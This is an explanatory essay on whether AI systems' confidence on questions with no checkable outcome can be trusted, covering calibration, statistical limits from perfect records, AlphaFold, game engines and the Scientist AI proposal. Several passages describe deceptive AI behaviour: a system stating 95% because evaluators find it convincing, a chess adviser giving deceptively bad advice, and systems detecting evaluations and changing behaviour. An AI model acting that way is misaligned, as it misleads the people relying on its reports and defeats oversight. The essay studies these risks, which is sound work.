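The theorems concern answers, but confidence estimates have the same problem. Suppose two systems give identical, well-calibrated percentages on every question anyone can check. On a question no one can check, one reports its own estimate of 60%, and the other reports 95% because evaluators find that number convincing. Their records are the same, so a calibration test can't distinguish them.

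AlphaFold avoided this problem because its confidence was checked against outcomes rather than judged by opinion. That makes its record more credible, but less relevant to systems that had no outcomes to learn from, because AlphaFold's calibration may have depended on them.

A system might learn calibration on checkable questions and keep it on the rest. Calibration does sometimes carry over from one kind of checkable question to another. GenCast and FGN stayed close to calibrated on record heat, at least against one reference dataset, but an ipTM map did not transfer reliably to other protein complexes. Researchers know this only because they had outcomes to check in both cases.

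### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a system has made 1,000 predictions with near certainty and all of them turned out to be right. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance is 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003.$$

A system that failed more than 0.3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record over 1,000 cases, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that a system with that record has a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

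| Independent cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A single failure in 1,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.47%. The limit rises much more when cases succeed or fail together. If the 1,000 predictions cover 50 storms, and the predictions for each storm are either all right or all wrong, there are only 50 independent cases and the limit is 5.8%.

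The limit applies only to new cases from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a program fails on every protein of a rare type, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the proteins that laboratories solve. A random sample of 1,000 solved proteins has a 37% chance of containing none of them, which would give the program a perfect record. If the same type makes up 20% of the proteins that laboratories can't solve, the program fails on at least 20% of those. The 0.3% limit still holds for solved proteins, where the failure rate is only 0.1%.

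Some knowledge of how the two groups differ allows a weaker guarantee. Let $p_k$ be the share of type $k$ among checkable cases, $q_k$ its share among uncheckable ones and $f_k$ the failure rate for that type in either group. If no type is more than $w$ times as common among the uncheckable cases, then

$$\sum_k q_kf_k\le w\sum_k p_kf_k.$$

With $w=10$, a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. In the protein example $w$ is 200, so the limit is 60%, which is too high to be useful. The inequality also requires every type to occur among the checkable cases, and someone has to know $w$ without seeing the uncheckable answers.

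Without any assumption linking the two groups, the record says almost nothing about the whole. In 2021, about 65% of human proteins had no experimental structure. If a program had a perfect record on 1,000 proteins chosen at random from the other 35%, its failure rate over all human proteins could still be as high as

$$0.35\times0.3\%+0.65\times100\%\approx65\%.$$

This is far too pessimistic for real proteins, because the same physics governs solved and unsolved proteins, and many unsolved ones have solved relatives. But we know this from biology rather than from the 1,000 successes.

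### From next year's protein to an unsolved chess position

How far the record carries over therefore depends on the question. The first of three cases is a protein that a laboratory will crystallise next year. It comes from nearly the same source as the proteins in AlphaFold's record, and the confidence head learned to predict the kind of score that researchers will be able to calculate from the new structure. The match isn't perfect, since laboratories' choice of proteins changes over time, but if that made AlphaFold's confidence less reliable, researchers could detect it by comparing its predictions with the new structures.

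How well AlphaFold's record carries over to a protein that will never be crystallised depends on why it won't be. If laboratories have no interest in it or no money to study it, its absence from the archive is no sign that AlphaFold has predicted it badly, and the record carries over about as well as it does to a protein solved next year. This assumes that, among predictions with the same confidence, those for unsolved proteins are wrong no more often than those for solved ones.

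That condition is doubtful if laboratories failed to solve a protein's structure because it is too flexible to form crystals. A disordered region has no single true shape to find. Biologists can test proteins between these extremes by other means, such as cross-linking. They could also solve the structures of a random sample of neglected proteins, which would provide a record for that group.

A chess middlegame also has a definite answer under perfect play, but no computer can work it out. That answer has therefore never been available for training an engine or recalibrating its stated chances, and those chances are based on games instead. Endgame tablebases give the answer for positions with few pieces, but they can't show how accurate an engine is in crowded ones, which it can misjudge for reasons, such as fortresses, that rarely arise with so few pieces.

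The best evidence that engines can be right about positions no one can check comes from Othello. When the game was solved, the engine's predictions held up in positions that had been too large to solve, as chess middlegames are now. This supports trusting a strong engine's clear verdict on an ordinary middlegame more than a grandmaster's. But the Othello engine gave no probabilities, so its record is no basis for reading a stated 90% as a 90% chance that the position is won with perfect play. KataGo's overconfident estimates against trained opponents are a reason for caution about unusual positions.

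The rules of chess define the right answer, but questions about society may not have one. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if a question matched nothing in the system's model. A forecast of whether a law would make people "better off" could match nothing in the model and also have no outcome to check it against.

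### Knowledge of the subject

To judge whether new cases are similar to old ones, people need to know something about the subject. Rathkopf makes this the basis of his account of how scientists can rely on programs whose inner workings they don't understand. He rejects the view that past success is enough. That view, which he says Duede calls "brute inductivism", would reduce evaluating scientific claims to accounting.

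In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that a network's past accuracy is typically not enough to justify a claim by the standards of most sciences, but is enough to suggest where to look. In one of his examples, a network learned to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry and was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Mathematicians took this as a sign of a real connection, found which geometric features mattered most, and eventually proved a theorem whose proof does not depend on the network's reliability.

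This is a good way to use an answer that experts can't judge at first, if they can later find independent support for it. It can make some answers checkable that seem uncheckable, but it doesn't help with a chess middlegame that nobody can solve or a law that never passes.

Rathkopf thinks Duede separates discovery from justification too sharply. He argues that reliability depends on the whole workflow around a program, including the steps that filter out its errors or warn users about them. For AlphaFold 3, these steps include its confidence scores and a ranking of candidate structures that penalises overlaps between atoms in different chains. The program still produces false structure in places, but biologists who know about disordered regions can read a low score there as a warning.

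Rathkopf's other example is SEEDS, a weather program that takes a few forecasts from a physics-based model and uses diffusion to generate a large ensemble, typically of 512 forecasts. A generated forecast might combine temperatures and pressures that can't occur together. The developers could not rule out such errors in individual forecasts, but if the errors are rare and not too correlated, they have little effect on a probability calculated from the whole ensemble. The developers also corrected known biases and tested the probabilities on weather the program had not seen. Rathkopf adds that success in such a test supports future forecasts only if future conditions are similar to those tested in the ways that affect performance, which forecasters have to judge from what they know about the atmosphere.

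Rathkopf builds on computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in relying on a reliable program even if nobody fully understands it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) groups the signs of reliability into technical performance, scientific practice and social processes. Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous science also requires knowing how and why a program fails. Rathkopf replies that scientists need to know the conditions in which errors occur, and enough about the subject to filter or qualify the output, but don't have to trace each error to its source inside the network.

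This requirement is hard to meet when researchers can't learn the answers, because they usually discover a program's failures by comparing its predictions with outcomes. Rathkopf concludes that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow for subjects without mature scientific knowledge. His account therefore supports trusting predictions for many unsolved proteins, since biologists know a great deal about proteins in general, but gives much less support for trusting a forecast of a new law's effects. Both of his examples come from fields where researchers regularly learn the answers, so they don't show that prior knowledge would be enough in fields where researchers can't.

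Past success also can't show what a network's accuracy depends on. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether protein science should rely on patterns that predict well but that people don't understand, and concludes that it depends. Some of these patterns may be artifacts, which are useful for prediction but aren't what scientists want to track. A pattern that came from how laboratories choose or prepare proteins could improve predictions for proteins whose structures they determine but mislead users about other proteins.

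### Trust in AI systems' answers

Some AI safety researchers use game engines to study trust rather than to argue that people should trust superhuman answers in general. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to give deceptively bad advice. The player wouldn't know which kind was advising. Since both would be far better at chess than the player, the experience might help people prepare for advice from more general AI systems. Each game ends with a result, which makes the experiment practical but would also make it an easier test than judging advice on questions that are never resolved.

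Deception also creates a problem for the statistical limit. AlphaFold's input doesn't indicate whether anyone will later solve the structure, so the program can't give better answers only where it will be checked. A language model can often infer from a question's wording whether the correct answer will ever be known. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. If a system does this, its checked answers aren't representative of the rest, however many are checked.

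Bengio and colleagues nevertheless make a case for optimism. They propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true without pursuing goals of its own. Its training data would separate verified facts, such as measurements and proofs, from claims people have made. If an article asserts that a drug works, the system would learn that someone made this claim. It would treat the drug's effectiveness as an unknown that might help explain the claim and the rest of the data. Its training would never reward it for what people did with its predictions.

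*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, pointed out that calibrated probabilities don't prevent deception or bias. A model that imitates human writing might estimate very accurately how often people write "AI will never surpass humans", but that frequency is not the probability that the sentence is true. The distinction between facts and claims addresses this weakness.

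Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, their system's answers would approach the probabilities that follow from its data and its prior, meaning its initial probabilities. For statements that nobody can observe, they make the weaker claim that the system would correctly judge whether such a probability lies within a given range. This claim depends on assumptions that they say still need testing, including that true facts usually explain the data better than other accounts do. They also acknowledge that the probabilities can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

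Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI, although it isn't an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might hold information that it can't express in statements. The two groups overlap, since Ward is an author of both papers. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution. The guarantees cover harm that would take many coordinated errors, but not mistakes caused by too little data.

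Bayes' rule shows how such a system should treat an uncheckable claim:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{false})}.$$

Suppose 1,000 articles say that a proposed law would reduce crime, and the system starts at 50%. If people would have written the same articles whether or not the claim was true, the articles aren't evidence either way and the probability stays at 50%. If the articles would be nine times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, the probability rises to 90%. A system that correctly reported 50% would be more useful to a legislator than one that repeated the articles' confidence. But if the law never passes, no one can observe its effects to check whether 50% or 90% was the better estimate.
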